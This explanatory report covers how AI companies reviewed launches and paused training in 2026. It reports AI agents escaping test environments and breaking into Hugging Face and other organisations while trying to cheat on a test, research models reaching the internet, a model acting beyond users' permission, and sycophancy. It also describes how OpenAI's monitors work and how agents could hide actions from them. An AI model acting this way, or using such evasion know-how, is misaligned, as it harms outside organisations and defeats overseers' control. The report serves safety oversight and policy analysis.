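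On the same day, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report with data and anonymised examples. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, the first will appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026, with further reports every six months. The first report therefore need not cover the decision of June 2025. To let readers judge the new rule, OpenAI would have to include the number of cases it investigated but did not refer to the police, and what the police found in the cases it did refer.

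Alerting parents is another form of escalation, and it depends just as much on detection. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. But Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found in October that alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

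#### What OpenAI and its critics dispute

Most of the evidence that could settle these disputes is not public. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and the shooter's interactions with its products. The company did not provide them, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce them. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

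In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that psychotherapists' legal duty to protect others does not extend to a chatbot company. McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) that the company also claims conversations with AI have the same constitutional protection as books and video games. OpenAI notes that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

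OpenAI also wants the full chat history to remain sealed, saying disclosure could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district reply that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and propose removing only the sensitive parts. The judge scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether to open the records and whether to move the case to Canada.

A ruling for the families would give AI companies a strong reason to take reviewers' warnings seriously. But if liability depended on what a company had already noticed, the ruling might also encourage companies to monitor less, because they wouldn't be liable for problems in accounts they never examined. A law could avoid this by requiring reasonable monitoring as well as referrals.

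Geist favours more transparency over more reports to the police. His concern about privacy is serious, because many people describe violent thoughts in fiction, in anger or while seeking help, and those seeking help may stop if they expect a visit from the police. If OpenAI published its criteria for referring users to the police and the number of mistaken referrals, outsiders could judge whether it has struck a reasonable balance. Criteria that were general enough would be of little use to someone planning an attack.

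### Matching the remedy to the failure

Adding another reviewer after every failure would have prevented few of these problems. Meta already had several sign-offs, and a bigger safety board would not have helped in India if Microsoft could still bypass it.

| Case | What failed | Requirement that might have helped | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft bypassed the gate | A technical lock on public access until reviewers approve | Microsoft's confirmation, after an earlier denial |
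| GPT-4o update | No launch test measured the harm | A sycophancy test, and a rule for following up testers' doubts | OpenAI's own account |
| Meta's chatbots | Reviewers approved a harmful rule | A child-safety specialist with a veto | An internal document that Meta confirmed |
| Grok on X | The main safeguards came after launch | A test of edits to real people before release | Public images, outside estimates and X's announcements |
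| Tumbler Ridge | The rule for telling police was too narrow | Trials on invented cases, and a second look after each change | OpenAI's letter and disputed claims in court |

The last column affects how confident we can be about each remedy. OpenAI has explained the GPT-4o decision in some detail, so it is well established that a test was missing. Outsiders can see that Grok's safeguards arrived late, but not why. If xAI's staff tested the editor and executives ignored the results, a testing requirement would not have been enough, and the company would also have needed someone who could stop the launch.

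In most of these cases, somebody noticed a sign of trouble before the company acted. This doesn't show that companies should act on every warning, because hindsight makes the important ones look clearer than they were. Most people who describe violence to a chatbot never commit it, and an update that feels slightly off to a tester may be safe.

Companies could test how well such warnings predict harm. Before each launch, every reviewer could privately rate their concern from one to five, and staff could check 90 days later whether the launches that worried reviewers most had caused more confirmed harm. Launches that the company delayed or changed would need to be analyzed separately, because nobody would know what harm the original version would have caused. After a few dozen launches, the company would have some evidence for deciding whether a vague doubt should lead to an extra day of testing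 or block a launch.

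## Models paused or withheld in 2026

A company that lets a reviewer's doubt block a launch has to accept delay and lost revenue. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training or withheld models several times over safety concerns. But the harm that led to the first pause happened during the companies' own tests, where no launch review applied.

| When | Decision | Trigger | When the public learned | Condition for resuming |
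|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | The breach of Hugging Face | In detail on 18 August | Each workload meets new controls |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra | Tests cannot rule out Critical cyber ability | Within a day | The work meets stricter security rules |
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | The breach and the Astra finding | 18 August | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
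| 20 September | OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | A research model reaches the internet | Within a week | Attacks on its own defences, then repairs |
| September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope | 28 September | Not public |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next flagship model | A higher standard that the company set itself | 26 October | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |

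The two companies supply most of this record. OpenAI mostly writes "we" when it describes a decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause, who approved it or whether anyone objected. The Preparedness Framework assigns release decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, but who ordered the pauses in training is less clear.

### The breach of Hugging Face

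In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems when some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

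OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. This can be reasonable, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to. But the company was not monitoring the model either. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

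OpenAI already had better safeguards on its public products in July. When it tested them, it concluded that they would have prevented the breach. It also replayed the agents' recorded activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran both tests itself, on an attack it had already studied, so they are weak evidence that it would catch a different one. In its August incident report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

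### Holding and releasing Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its next model, Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Following its framework's rule on Critical models, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

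OpenAI was right to act before it was certain. It did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and waiting until then would have left staff using the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

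By 1 September, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did so.

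These are large improvements, but a model that fails to refuse about one jailbreak in 12 still depends heavily on filters and account checks. OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low for release. A model can also do well in a test based on a known incident and behave worse in a new situation.

OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to add all paying ChatGPT users within days, according to the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. A few days is too short for the first group to reveal much about rare misuse. The separate limit on advanced cyber work probably gave more protection, because OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to do that work before extending access to more defenders.

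Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that some outside experts worried that Astra writes out less of its reasoning. OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, so they may have less information about the model that most needs monitoring.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing (running a model to produce output) it covers, although the company says the figure varies substantially between workloads. At 20 per cent, monitoring a test that used $1 million of inference would cost about another $200,000. Constantin describes monitoring as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high, because it would take a sixth of the combined bill in this example and a smaller share of all the company's computing.

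The money pays for increasingly thorough checks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

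Other costs are harder to measure. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek. However, OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. Companies that run frontier models can probably still afford to monitor them.

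### The second escape and the withheld model

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had much improved since July, but containment failed again, about three weeks after the large run restarted.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This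 is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical partly for its ability to find difficult routes into well-protected systems.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Independent confirmation of the repairs would be a stronger condition for restarting than the company's own assurance.

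While training was paused, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model sometimes did things the user had not permitted. This is the clearest case in the record of a release gate stopping a launch, since OpenAI had already planned a date and acted on test results rather than on harm to a customer.

Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli compared the model to a car with brakes that sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate releasing it. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI does not appear to have published what result would allow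 a release.

### Anthropic's pauses and the Mythos models

Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July, saying that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Gioino reports that the models were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

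Before these disclosures, Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what customers might do with it, giving selected defenders access first through Project Glasswing. Amodei later said that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The restrictions made it harder for criminals to use Mythos, but limiting who can use a model cannot stop it from attacking an outside organisation during the company's own tests.

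Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. It moved the start of pretraining, the most expensive stage, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

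The Tech Trenches post objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when training starts. It nevertheless accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's account five weeks later. The prospectus is the better evidence because false statements in it carry legal risk, but it can't show whether the extra time made the next model safer.

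Competition also affects how long a company is willing to wait. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

### Whether the gates worked or came too late

The gates arguably worked. Anthropic held back Mythos for months, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after planning a release date. Each decision delayed a product the company could have sold. OpenAI also changed how it handled Astra within a day of the first warning because of the rule on Critical models.

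Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that before release, models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards were not in place. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Its claims are unproven, and some of the incidents may have been minor, but a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent incidents in testing.

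The evidence for Chan's concern is stronger. Outsiders cannot know what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public, and they rarely hear about risky models that passed review too easily. The breaches during testing, by contrast, had victims, and Hugging Face reported its own breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible. The release gates probably prevented some harm, but they could not protect organisations from models still in testing.

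### Gates before training and internal use

A company should require approval before it starts or resumes a frontier training run, before it tests dangerous abilities, and before its staff use the model for real work. OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases address starting and resuming training runs. Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use.

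A company has to approve training based on a forecast, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Forecasts can be too low, as OpenAI's was in July, so companies should prepare for a model one level more dangerous than they expect. Staff can then test the model at intervals during training and stop the run if it becomes more dangerous than the protections can handle.

The approval for a test of dangerous abilities should identify which safeguards would distort the results and which can stay in place. Testers may have to switch off the model's refusals, but they can still keep it isolated, monitor it and be ready to stop it. Baronchelli notes that tests of individual agents can't always predict how they will behave in a group, so the approval should also state how many agents may run together.

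OpenAI has since built part of such a gate into its servers. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), researchers must link every agent workload to an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from the model, OpenAI's central stop control, Control Room, checks whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, no requests go through. But it only enforces approvals, so it would also let a job run if its safety case had been approved carelessly.

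Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to slow the development of more powerful models. But a rule meant to contain a model also has to cover safety work, because the summer's breaches happened during safety tests for dangerous abilities.

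Early gates will delay some of the research that could make models safer. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. Other companies could likewise give safety researchers priority without exempting them from the controls.

Trust and safety staff could contribute to these gates even when the danger comes from the model rather than a user. They have experience handling urgent alerts, keeping incident records and telling people they have been harmed. Before a test begins, they could agree with the security team on who will stop the agents, who will contact an outside organisation if an agent reaches that organisation's systems, and how quickly. They could also rehearse on a weekend to check whether those people respond.
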